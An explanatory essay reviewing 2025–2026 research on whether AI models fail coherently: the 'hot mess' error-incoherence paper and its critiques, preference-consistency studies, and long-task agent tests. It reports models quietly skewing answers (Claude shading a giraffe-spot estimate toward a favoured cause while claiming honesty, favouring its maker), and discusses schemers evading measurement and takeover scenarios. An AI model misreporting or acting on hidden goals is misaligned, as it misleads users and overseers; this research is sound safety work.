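In January 2026 Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues replaced the raters' judgments with repeated tests. Their measure is error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance between attempts and not from bias, a consistent mistake. For a set of questions, the team added up the variance on every question *q* and divided it by the total error:

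error-incoherence = Σ variance(*q*) / Σ error(*q*)

The team did the research in the summer of 2025. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. All of them write out their reasoning before they answer.

| Task | Correct result | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (general knowledge), both multiple choice | The right option | 3 attempts with each of 10 sets of worked examples |
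| SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems | Code that passes every test | 30 runs |
| Model-Written Evals, questions about AI risk, such as how a model feels about being disconnected | The option labelled as safe | 30 attempts |
| Synthetic optimizer, a mathematical exercise | The lowest point of a surface | 4,096 starting points |

The software problems show how error splits into bias and variance when there is more than one way to be wrong. Suppose a problem has ten tests. If a model's code fails the same two tests on all 30 runs, all of the error is bias. If it fails a different pair of tests on each run, most of the error is variance.

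### Longer reasoning goes with less consistent errors

The team's most robust finding is that models' errors were less consistent on questions that made them reason longer. The team sorted the questions by average reasoning length, split them into groups of equal size, and measured each group separately. On SWE-bench, where the team counted actions, o3-mini's error-incoherence started lowest but rose most steeply, while o4-mini's started higher and rose more slowly. On GPQA, the different sizes of Qwen3 had nearly the same error-incoherence at a given reasoning length, although the larger ones got more answers right.

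In one case, Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about being disconnected on almost every attempt. The team chose this example because it was among the most variable in the data. They also asked the safety questions without multiple-choice options. Because these replies had no fixed answer to compare against, the team converted each one into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how widely the replies spread. With a few exceptions, the spread was greater when the models reasoned for longer.

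Models think longer about harder questions, so difficulty could explain why their errors are less consistent when they reason longer. To check, the team compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were much less consistent in the longer half. The team found the same on SWE-bench when they split runs by the number of actions.

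*Another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, offers a different explanation. A short argument may make only one or two of the options seem plausible, while a long one can lead to almost any of them. If so, the pattern comes from the questions rather than the models. This is a good objection to the idea that models lose track of what they are doing as they think. It matters less for predicting failures, because if long problems allow more kinds of mistake, mistakes on them will vary whatever the cause.

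Longer thinking also isn't harmful in itself. When the team raised models' reasoning budgets through the companies' own settings, accuracy improved and errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. The team suspected that a larger budget helps models find and correct their mistakes, and looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" in their reasoning. On GPQA, the count had no clear relationship with error-incoherence. On MMLU, the models that wrote "Wait" more often on a question made less consistent errors on that question.

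### Do larger models make messier errors?

The hot-mess theory is about intelligence, so the more direct test is to keep the questions fixed and change the model. The team used model size as a rough stand-in for intelligence. They grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model, which has 32 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), reasoned about them.

Larger models made fewer errors in every group. As models grew, their remaining errors became more consistent on the easy questions and less consistent on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. Bias fell at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on hard questions. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.4 and a variance of 0.4, and a large one has 0.1 and 0.2. The large model has half the variance, but its error-incoherence is higher, at 0.67 compared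 with 0.5.

When the team repeated the test with Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3, error-incoherence on the hardest MMLU questions rose with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM pointed out that Gemma 3's errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions. RobertM thought that the rising slopes for Qwen3 looked like noise and that the paper's abstract had emphasized the exceptions. This criticism seems fair, because the theory says that more intelligent agents tend to be less coherent, and these results show that only for some models on the hardest questions. The results support a more modest claim, that making a model larger doesn't reliably make its errors consistent.

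### A model that learned to walk downhill

In the experiment that comes closest to addressing goals, the team trained its own models to see whether they would first learn which goal to pursue or first become good at pursuing goals. If competence comes first, a model could skillfully pursue the wrong goal, as in most takeover stories.

They defined a surface by the formula

f(*x*) = ½ (*x* − *b*)ᵀ *A* (*x* − *b*)

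where *x* is a position described by four numbers, *b* is the lowest point, and *A* sets how steeply the surface rises in each direction. The surface was like a long, narrow valley, curving 50 times more sharply in one direction than in another. An ordinary program walked downhill in steps of fixed length, and the team recorded 20,000 of its walks, each 4,096 steps long. They then trained small language models, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to read a position and write out the program's next step digit by digit.

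Finally, each model took 2,048 steps on its own from 4,096 new starting points. Larger models followed the original program for longer and finished nearer the bottom. As model size increased, bias fell much faster than variance, so error-incoherence rose. The team concluded that the models learned the correct objective faster than they learned to carry out long sequences of actions reliably.

RobertM objected that the small models' bias came from a lack of ability rather than a wrong goal. He argued that because every model was copying the same program, the experiment can't show how often a model would acquire a wrong goal. A commenter replied that the result is still some evidence that models learn the right target first, and that the real question is how strong that evidence is.

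"Incoherence" also has a slightly different meaning here. The models always output the digit they assigned the highest probability, so a second walk from the same starting point would have been identical to the first. The variance must therefore come from differences between starting points, whereas in the multiple-choice tests a model could answer the same question differently each time.

### Averaging many attempts

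Combining several attempts is a well-known way to reduce variance. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to every GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As expected from theory, a group of *E* attempts had about 1/*E* of the variance of a single attempt, while the bias stayed the same. For example, if a single attempt has a squared bias of 0.2 and a variance of 0.2, its error-incoherence is 0.5. Averaging four attempts reduces the variance to 0.05 and error-incoherence to 0.2, and averaging 32 reduces error-incoherence to about 0.03.

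Error-incoherence depends on both the model and how people use it. The same o4-mini looks erratic when it answers once and quite consistent when many of its answers are averaged. Hägele and colleagues note that this is often impractical for an agent acting in the world, because actions such as sending an email can't be repeated and averaged. They expect other kinds of error correction to work similarly, though, and an AI that could check its plans before acting might remove much of its variance.

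### When identical errors count as incoherent

A high score suggests a model that makes a different mistake every time, but it needn't mean that. The following example isn't from the paper, though it uses the squared-error formula in the paper's appendix. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer with probability *p* and is otherwise right. Write the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1), so that the model's average answer is (1 − *p*, *p*). Then

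bias² = *p*² + *p*² = 2*p*²

Each wrong answer has a squared distance of 2 from the right one, so the total error is 2*p*. Variance is what remains after subtracting the squared bias:

variance = 2*p* − 2*p*² = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

error-incoherence = 2*p*(1 − *p*) / 2*p* = 1 − *p*

If the model is wrong one time in ten and always makes the same error, its squared bias is 0.02, its variance is 0.18 and its error-incoherence is 0.9. The measure reflects the model's switching between right and wrong answers, not how similar the wrong answers are to each other. By this formula, an AI that sabotaged one job in ten, always in the same way and for the same reason, would look like a hot mess.

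Combining questions of unequal difficulty changes the result again. Suppose the model gives the same wrong answer 10% of the time on one question and 90% of the time on another, and otherwise answers correctly. The separate scores are 0.9 and 0.1, which average 0.5. But the team's method divides the summed variances (0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36) by the summed errors (0.2 + 1.8 = 2.0). The result is 0.18, because the question the model usually gets wrong contributes most of the error.

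The paper's main multiple-choice results use another version, based on Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It averages a model's answers by multiplying probabilities together instead of adding them. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, worked out what this does when each attempt is a single letter. The average then lands almost entirely on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias nearly vanishes and all of the error counts as variance, however rare the errors are. In general, if *g* is the share of attempts that give the right answer and *m* is the share that give the most common answer, then

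error-incoherence ≈ (1 − *m*) / (1 − *g*)

For the model with one favourite wrong answer, the two versions compare like this:

| How often it gives the wrong answer | Squared-error version | Kullback–Leibler version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | about 1 |
| 40% | 0.6 | about 1 |
| 60% | 0.4 | about 0.67 |
| 90% | 0.1 | about 0.11 |

Graham and colleagues also ran invented answers through the original team's code. A model that was right eight times out of nine scored 1.000, the maximum. One that gave the same wrong answer eight times out of nine scored 0.125. A model that spread nine answers evenly over three options scored 0.940, slightly less than one that leaned towards the right option.

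They argue that this alone could produce the apparent effect of size. Imagine 100 questions with 30 attempts at each. A small model gives the same wrong answer every time on 20 questions, which makes 600 errors. It also slips on 6 of the 30 attempts at each of another 30 questions, which adds 180. Its error-incoherence is about 180/780, or 0.23. A large model gives the same wrong answer every time on only 2 questions, which makes 60 errors, and slips at the same rate on 10 others, which adds 60. Its error-incoherence is 60/120, or 0.5. The large model changes its answer a third as often as the small one, but its error-incoherence is more than twice as high.

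Graham and colleagues therefore applied four simpler measures to the original data for Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 on the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions. They calculated how evenly a model's answers were spread over the options, how often two attempts disagreed, how often an attempt differed from the model's most common answer, and how often a model missed a question it usually got right. In every family, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. Error-incoherence, however, was higher for the largest Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models than for the smallest.

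These results are compatible, because the original measure describes the errors a model still makes, and the new ones describe how often it contradicts itself. On these questions, larger models contradict themselves less, though anyone who hears that they are "more incoherent" will probably assume the opposite. The re-measurement doesn't settle the finding about reasoning length. The problem with single letters is also less of a concern for the results from Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's models, because on GPQA the team mainly asked those models to give a probability for each option.

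### The prediction of industrial accidents

Hägele and colleagues predict from their results that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal that nobody trained for. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. The accident could kill as many people as a plot would, but it would have no connection to the AI's next failure. A second copy of the AI might run the plant perfectly, or forget a valve for some unrelated reason. Sohl-Dickstein wrote in his earlier essay that this kind of failure is less likely to come as a surprise.

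The prediction combines the finding about length with an expectation that people will give AIs longer and harder jobs. It also relies on variance building up over many actions. If each of a thousand actions adds a small random deviation, the deviations accumulate unless something corrects them, and many real-world actions can't be undone.

The authors make an important exception for badly specified training goals. They divide bias into two parts:

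bias = bias from missing the training goal + bias in the training goal itself

Bias has two parts. The first is the gap between what a model does on average and what its training rewarded, and the second is the gap between what the training rewarded and what people wanted. Making a model more capable should shrink the variance and the first part of the bias but not the second, which would eventually make up nearly all of the error.

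Suppose the furniture maker from earlier trains its purchasing AI to minimize the price of screws and forgets to penalize screws that snap. A weak AI buys bad screws on some days and good ones on others, while a strong one finds the cheapest bad screws on the market and buys them every time. The failures become more consistent as the AI improves.

Hägele and colleagues worry about cases where the training goal is seriously wrong, and conclude that researchers should give relatively more attention to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted. But they believed that none of their own tasks had such a goal, so they didn't test this case. Many takeover stories fall under this exception to the prediction of accidents, including Gwern's, in which the AI wants exactly the reward that its training gave it. The prediction applies more naturally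 to stories like that of Sable, an AI whose strange preferences nobody trained for on purpose.

### The quarrel over the paper

In a post soon after the paper appeared, RobertM objected to its conclusions more than to its data. He allowed that the team could have honestly reported that errors were less consistent on longer tasks. But he thought that the paper, and especially the accompanying blog post and Twitter thread, shifted from a technical meaning of "incoherence" to the ordinary one. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score as extremely incoherent, and RobertM asked why anyone should infer that it wouldn't pursue goals against people's interests. He also accused the team of ruling out by assumption deceptive schemers, AIs that behave well while people are watching.

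One commenter thought even the finding about length was obvious. The commenter argued that everyone makes more mistakes on complicated tasks, and there is no reason for the steady pursuit of a wrong goal to increase at the same rate, so mistakes are bound to make up a larger share of failures. Another commenter replied that it would be more surprising if that share also rose as models got smarter. The evidence for that rise later proved the weakest.

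One of the paper's authors agreed that the name had caused a lot of confusion and proposed "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more exact description. This author also agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The team revised the blog post, and Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the original version, which he said they had put together much more hastily than the paper. They also revised the paper. Some of the changes to the blog post are easy to compare:

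| Original blog post | Revised blog post |
|---|---|
| "Variance dominates on complex tasks" | "Errors are variance dominated on long tasks" |
| "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" | "Scale doesn't imply errors will be more coherent" |
| Results "are evidence" for the accident prediction | Results "are a piece of evidence" for it |
| A warning that unpredictable AI is still dangerous | A warning that the method needs well-defined targets |

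The revised paper calls the measure "error-incoherence" but keeps a strong conclusion, suggesting that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and serve no stable goal.

Sohl-Dickstein defended that conclusion by arguing that measurements of how errors change with scale have often held up from toy systems to large models. He trusted them more than thought experiments as a guide to superintelligence. He also thought that RobertM's imaginary model would be good news, because if variance makes up most of its error, any unwanted goal it pursues will vary between copies and from day to day. He said that schemers fit the framework well, since consistently bringing about an outcome that people don't want is a form of bias.

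The answer about schemers holds only if the schemer acts on its plan at almost every opportunity. A schemer that strikes one time in ten scores 0.9 for incoherence on the squared-error version, as in the example above. One that is still waiting gives the right answers, so it adds no bias for the tests to detect. RobertM made much the same point when replying to another commenter, saying that schemers could look "incoherent" but friendly while people were measuring them.

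The two sides also argued about how hard it is to build a maximizer. Hägele and colleagues describe language models as dynamical systems, whose state changes step by step according to rules. Of all possible such systems, those that optimize one fixed goal are extremely rare, so they don't expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. RobertM replied, in a rebuttal written by Claude Opus 4.5, that systems that produce grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them because it isn't a random search. Sohl-Dickstein agreed and said this was his point, since people have to work hard for every property they want.

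RobertM had anticipated that reply too, noting that AI companies are working very hard to build systems that solve difficult problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are trying to reduce total error and put no meaningful pressure on how it divides into bias and variance. This distinction is reasonable for a model that still makes errors, but it is less reassuring about a takeover plot. A plot needs only enough consistency to succeed, and the companies' efforts would provide that whichever kind of error shrank first.

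A more sympathetic commenter tried to explain how the measurements relate to the danger. The commenter argued that if training produced a powerful general planner with the wrong objective, it would know the best way to reach that objective and would usually take it, so its failures should look alike. Varied failures would therefore be evidence against such a planner. The commenter thought this evidence was extremely weak but was glad that somebody had found a way to collect any.

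When a model gives the same wrong answer to a chemistry question 30 times, the cause is probably a misconception about chemistry rather than a goal of answering wrongly. Most of the "bias" in these experiments is of this kind, so it tells us little about goals. The questions about AI risk come closer to testing goals, but they measure only a model's answers about what it would do.

### Later tests

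Two other studies give mixed evidence on the theory. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that AI agents often become less consistent from run to run as models get larger, even as they improve in other respects. This fits the hot-mess theory better than Graham and colleagues' re-measurement does. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found 61 cases in which an agent approached a hard question in much the same way every time, and the agent's answers were scored as wrong in 52 of them. So failures on hard tasks can be quite consistent. But the study counted a question as hard if models usually got it wrong, so a high failure rate was to be expected.

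Graham and colleagues also ran a new test on 16 models from OpenAI and Anthropic, some much newer than Sonnet 4. The researchers suspected that models often vary their answers because a question is ambiguous or because they have no preference but still have to pick an answer. So they wrote 175 short questions with high stakes or clear answers, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, or what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. They asked each model every question 20 times and let it answer freely. Claude Opus 4.8, itself one of the 16 models, then sorted the answers into groups, putting two answers in different groups if a single agent couldn't sincerely hold both.

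The 16 models rarely contradicted themselves. They averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question, and depending on the model, 71% to 94% of the questions got the same position all 20 times. Graham and colleagues designed the test to catch only glaring contradictions, so they don't claim that it proves the models coherent. But the results do suggest that Sonnet 4's wavering about disconnection, when it had to choose between two options, may not be typical of how models answer when they can explain themselves.

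The least coherent models were ones that researchers had deliberately made worse. Researchers who study misalignment often take an ordinary model and train it further on one narrow bad habit. One such model, trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws, gave five incompatible identities when Graham and colleagues asked it 20 times who it was. Another, trained on harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, often claimed to be Hitler, but it was just as likely to answer "Hitler" when a user asked "Who am I?"

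The models with the worst behaviour had no stable character behind it, which fits the hot-mess theory, but the extra training may simply have damaged them. The two most incoherent models, one trained on insecure code and one on cheating at tasks, also lost 16 and 20 percentage points on a test of school mathematics. In a separate trial with models trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, mixing ordinary examples into the training data brought coherence back to normal. Graham and colleagues ran only a few such trials, so nobody yet knows whether a model could learn a harmful goal by a less crude method and stay consistent about it.

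## Do language models have consistent preferences?

The hot-mess measurements require a right answer to compare with a model's answer. There is no known right answer to whether an AI should prefer a horse to a kayak, so researchers who study preferences compare a model's choices with each other. They ask the model to choose between the two outcomes in each of thousands of pairs, then check whether a utility function could have produced the choices.

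### Choosing between pairs

Several later studies have borrowed the method used in *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The team described two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, and told the model to reply with one letter. They usually asked each question ten times. They also swapped the order of the options, because a model may favour one letter whatever it stands for.

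Three of the outcomes illustrate this: global poverty falls by 10%, the model receives a horse, and the model receives a kayak. Here is how often two imaginary models might choose the first outcome in each pair.

| Pair | Model with a cycle | Consistent model |
|---|---|---|
| Less poverty or a horse | 80% | 84% |
| A horse or a kayak | 80% | 84% |
| Less poverty or a kayak | 20% | 98% |

The first model usually prefers less poverty to a horse, a horse to a kayak, and a kayak to less poverty. These preferences form a cycle, like those of Omohundro's traveller, so no utility function fits them.

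The second model also varies its answers, but a utility function can describe it if we allow for some noise. Mazeika and colleagues treated the utility of each outcome as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ². The chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. Suppose each variance is 0.5, so that the bottom of the fraction is 1. The first two rows of the table then put less poverty one unit above a horse, and a horse one unit above a kayak, because Φ(1) is 84%. Less poverty must therefore be two units above a kayak, and Φ(2) is 98%, which matches the third row. A good fit means that numbers estimated from some pairs correctly predict the model's choices on others.

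### Larger models, fewer cycles

Mazeika and colleagues applied this method to 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models, using 500 outcomes. These make 124,750 possible pairs, so the team asked about only some of them, concentrating on pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value.

In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. A model that answered by tossing a coin would produce cycles in 25% of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers to the three pairwise questions form a cycle. The fitted utilities also predicted choices more accurately as models got larger. Larger models valued gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, closer to the gambles' expected utility, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem requires of a maximizer.

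The team also asked questions without listing options, such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the outcome with their highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were more opposed to futures in which someone had reversed their preferences, which resembles the paperclip maximizer's resistance to a new goal. But they also tended to be more opposed to gaining power by coercion. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models have value systems in a meaningful sense, though they found no sign that current models actively resist having their values changed.

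Their treatment of indifference is less well supported. When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" whichever option came first. It consistently chose $10,000 over the car, and the car over $1,000. The team interpreted the repeated "A" as expressing indifference, and found that counting such answers as 50–50 made the fitted utilities more accurate. But a preferential gap, like the one between a park and a clinic in Thornley's argument, could produce the same answers, probably over a wider range of sums than indifference would.

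### Adding "no preference"

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability in the cultural values of five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They changed only the format of 180 questions from international opinion surveys. Reversing the order of the answers, or asking for an answer's number instead of its wording, often moved a model's answers by more than one standard deviation of the differences between countries.

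In another test, the models judged cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. Asking the models for reasons before a rating significantly changed the results for three of the six kinds of value. So did telling the model it was a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach.

Khan and colleagues then retested the finding about human lives by asking GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a four-point scale that forced it to lean one way or the other. It again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint labelled "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair. They concluded that a model's answers depend largely on how researchers ask for them and don't reveal stable preferences.

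This doesn't directly contradict *Utility Engineering*, because the variations tested there all still made the model choose. To check whether wording mattered, Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions into six other languages, introduced typing errors and changed the labels. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version stayed much the same.

Suppose a shopper doesn't care which of two brands of salt to buy, but picks the blue packet 60% of the time. Two purchases will differ 48% of the time, so someone who saw only a few would call the shopper inconsistent. But over 100 purchases, there is about a 97% chance that most will be blue. Averaging reveals a real tendency, but the shopper would still answer "no preference" in a survey and wouldn't go out of their way to get the blue packet.

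GPT-4o's ranking of countries could be a weak tendency of this kind. Its neutral answers don't prove that, because training may have taught it that "no preference" is the acceptable reply to a question about the value of lives. Neither format shows what GPT-4o would do if it had to allocate medicine.

Later work suggests that models hold some preferences firmly and others hardly at all. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to abstract questions about the values, which removed the weakest preferences from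 the ranking. But when models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlations fell to around zero or below.

### Making models do what they choose

People often say they prefer one thing and then choose another, and a model that only types a letter doesn't have to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore told 20 models, ranging from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to carry out whichever task they picked.

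When models chose which of two questions to answer, more capable models again had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67. Some of this correlation came from weaker models that strongly favoured whichever option was in a certain position. Without them the correlation was −0.60, and a correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. In a separate test with professional tasks, such as work from finance or real estate, removing these models left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance.

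Wang and colleagues prefer the results that include every model, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is reasonable if the worry is that a trader could exploit the model. But Mazeika's team had treated the same habit as a sign of indifference. If they were right, part of the trend comes from models no longer breaking ties in a crude way, which needn't mean that their preferences have become firmer.

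The models did have some clear preferences. They were more likely to choose the shorter of two jobs when the work was dull, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors, and this difference was larger in more capable models. They also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would probably dislike. Wang and colleagues point out that developers had no obvious reason to train models to avoid dull work. But it isn't clear how much a long list of temperatures burdens a model, if at all, so even these choices may have lower stakes than they would for a person.

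### Will a model work for what it prefers?

The most direct test is to offer a model something it ranks highly and check whether it tries harder. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first repeated the earlier method on seven newer models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices the researchers had held back. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the study, the newer models also showed some of the same odd rankings, such as valuing atheists and Muslims much more than Christians.

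The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for imaginary competitions. Zhou and Ackerman told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome from either the top third or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of other AI models compared the entries without being told what the sponsor had promised. Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt to check that the quality of the entries could change at all.

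| Entries compared | How often the first kind won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort or no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful cause or no cause | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The models wrote noticeably better when asked to try harder, so they weren't already doing their best, but the promise of a preferred outcome didn't get them to improve. In the last row, however, the models did worse work for causes that training had probably taught them to avoid. The purpose of a task can therefore affect the quality of the work even if a model's detailed ranking of outcomes doesn't.

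*When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, measured how each of five frontier models ranked 72 possible recipients of donations. Two ways of asking produced almost the same ranking, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.92. The rankings also predicted which recipients the models would advise a user to donate to, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, though asking for donation advice is close to asking for the preference in another way. The models also refused more often when a question involved recipients they ranked low.

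The ranking of recipients mattered much less when correct answers to a reading test would earn a recipient money. Two models scored less than one percentage point higher for recipients they preferred, and one tended to score slightly lower. On longer tasks that required tools, Slama and colleagues found no effect, but they used only ten recipients for each model and could have missed a small effect. They suggest that training models to be helpful may overwhelm weaker preferences.

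Models can also act on their values without telling the user. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all the world's giraffes. The user mentioned a bet that would send money to a good or a bad cause, depending on whether the estimate was above a threshold. In one case, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first calculated 54 million, revised this to 48 million and then 41 million, and settled on 36 million, while insisting that it was giving its honest best estimate.

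Betley and colleagues found a similar bias in more ordinary requests. Claude Opus 4.8 rated the AI bubble as less likely to burst when the user was considering investing in Anthropic, its maker, than in OpenAI. When users asked models to choose randomly between two leisure activities, several models tended to choose the one they had ranked higher elsewhere. In an exploratory experiment, models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. Many of these biases were small, and some of the tasks were artificial.

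Zhou and Ackerman's models had to write a better essay for a chance at the outcome they preferred, whereas Claude could secure the donation by changing a number. This difference may explain why preferences affected Claude's answer but not the essays. If so, models may be most likely to act on their preferences when doing so is easy and the answer is hard to check.

Asking a model what it wants isn't a reliable way to predict its behaviour. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) had models diagnose patients or defer the decision. They used these choices to estimate how bad each model considered a missed illness, a false alarm and a deferral. The estimated weights matched 61% to 82% of a model's decisions, depending on the model, while the weights the models reported matched only 24% to 60%. Some of the better fit was easy to achieve,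 because in some settings the models almost always deferred.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar mismatch in games. When models played, they gave less weight to a partner's winnings and to the environment than their answers to standard preference questions had implied.

### A ranking or a goal?

A maximizer also has to know how much better one outcome is than another, and models are less consistent about amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models what a described person would pay for flights, apartments and hotels. Someone who would pay $300 for one flight and $200 for another should be indifferent between the first flight and the second plus $100. The models' answers broke this rule so badly that no single utility function could summarize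 them. The models were judging another person's preferences and might be more consistent about their own, but the result is a reason to doubt precise figures such as ten American lives for one Japanese life.

A single model may also have more than one ranking. As its title indicates, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports something like the committee of utility functions that one of Thornley's readers proposed. A research summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes an internal signal that predicts and steers a model's choices whichever persona it adopts. When the model played an evil character, its preferences tended to be the opposite of the usual assistant's. The fitted utilities may therefore describe the character that researchers happened to question, and a different prompt could produce another character.

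There is good evidence that language models rank outcomes, at least when they have to choose. Several teams have found such rankings in different models, and the rankings predict choices that the researchers hadn't used to construct them. The evidence that models have goals is much weaker, because a goal has to persist when something gets in the way, and most of these experiments ended after a single reply. Claude's giraffe estimate comes closest, since Claude kept revising the number until the money would go to the good cause. But nobody tested whether Claude would still have tried to help that cause in the next conversation, or after the user had found another way to settle the bet.

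## Do AI agents keep to one goal over long tasks and across situations?

Claude's giraffe estimate lasted for a single reply, but a takeover plot would take months or years. An AI could stay on course for that long by sticking to a goal that people gave it for a task, without pursuing it elsewhere. It could also have a goal of its own that it carries from one situation to another. A secret plot needs a goal of this second kind, but most tests of long tasks measure how well an agent sticks to the goal it was given.

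Behaviour that looks purposeful can also come from noise or habit. Suppose an AI agent that books train tickets sends a traveller through Leeds when there was a direct train. If it does this once in twenty runs, for no reason anyone can find, the detour is probably noise. If it does it every time, even after being told that Leeds station has closed, it has a habit. If it responds to the closure by booking a bus to Leeds, it is probably pursuing a plan that involves Leeds. Repeating a task helps to rule out noise. To tell a habit from a plan, researchers have to block the agent's usual route or change what it believes, and then see whether it adapts.

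### How long can an agent stay on task?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures their "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers time human experts on many tasks, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%.

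The tasks in the original time-horizon calculation mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, so METR needed longer tasks as models improved. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated time horizons of up to 27 hours for the best public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025. It estimates that time horizons on its largely software tasks now double about every 3.6 months.

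If a model completes half of its attempts at 27-hour tasks, losing the goal can explain at most the other half. If its chance of failure were the same in every hour, it would be about 2.5% per hour, and the model would almost never get through a working year of 2,000 hours. But if time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would reach 2,000 hours in less than two years. Neither calculation is a forecast, because some failures come from lack of skill rather than a lost goal, agents can recover from lapses, and the trend may not continue.

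These results look like planning, because habit alone won't produce a program that takes a day of skilled work. But the goal comes from someone else, and it usually stays in the model's context as a written instruction. METR's figures therefore measure how well a model pursues an assigned goal. They also give some indication of how well it could pursue a goal of its own, since an agent that can't finish a long task for someone else is unlikely to finish one for itself.

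### The vending machine

Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs designed *Vending-Bench* (2025) to test agents on a job that is easy at every step but very long. The agent runs a simulated vending machine. It starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, emails suppliers, restocks the machine and sets prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the early models, ended with an average of about $2,200 in cash and inventory, while a person doing the same job ended with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

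Every model failed in some runs. An agent would misread a delivery date or forget an order, then start doing things that had little to do with selling drinks. In one run, Claude decided to close the business, noticed that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between the failures and the point at which a model's context window (the text it can take in at once) filled up, so running out of memory doesn't seem to explain them.

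Such a breakdown seems to start at random, since the same model could run a sound business on its next attempt. After that, the behavior looks more like a habit, because agents rarely recovered. This may be because a model tends to continue in the manner of what it has already written, which by then included a lot about the FBI. Restarting the agent with the same stock and bank balance but no record of its earlier writing would help to test this.

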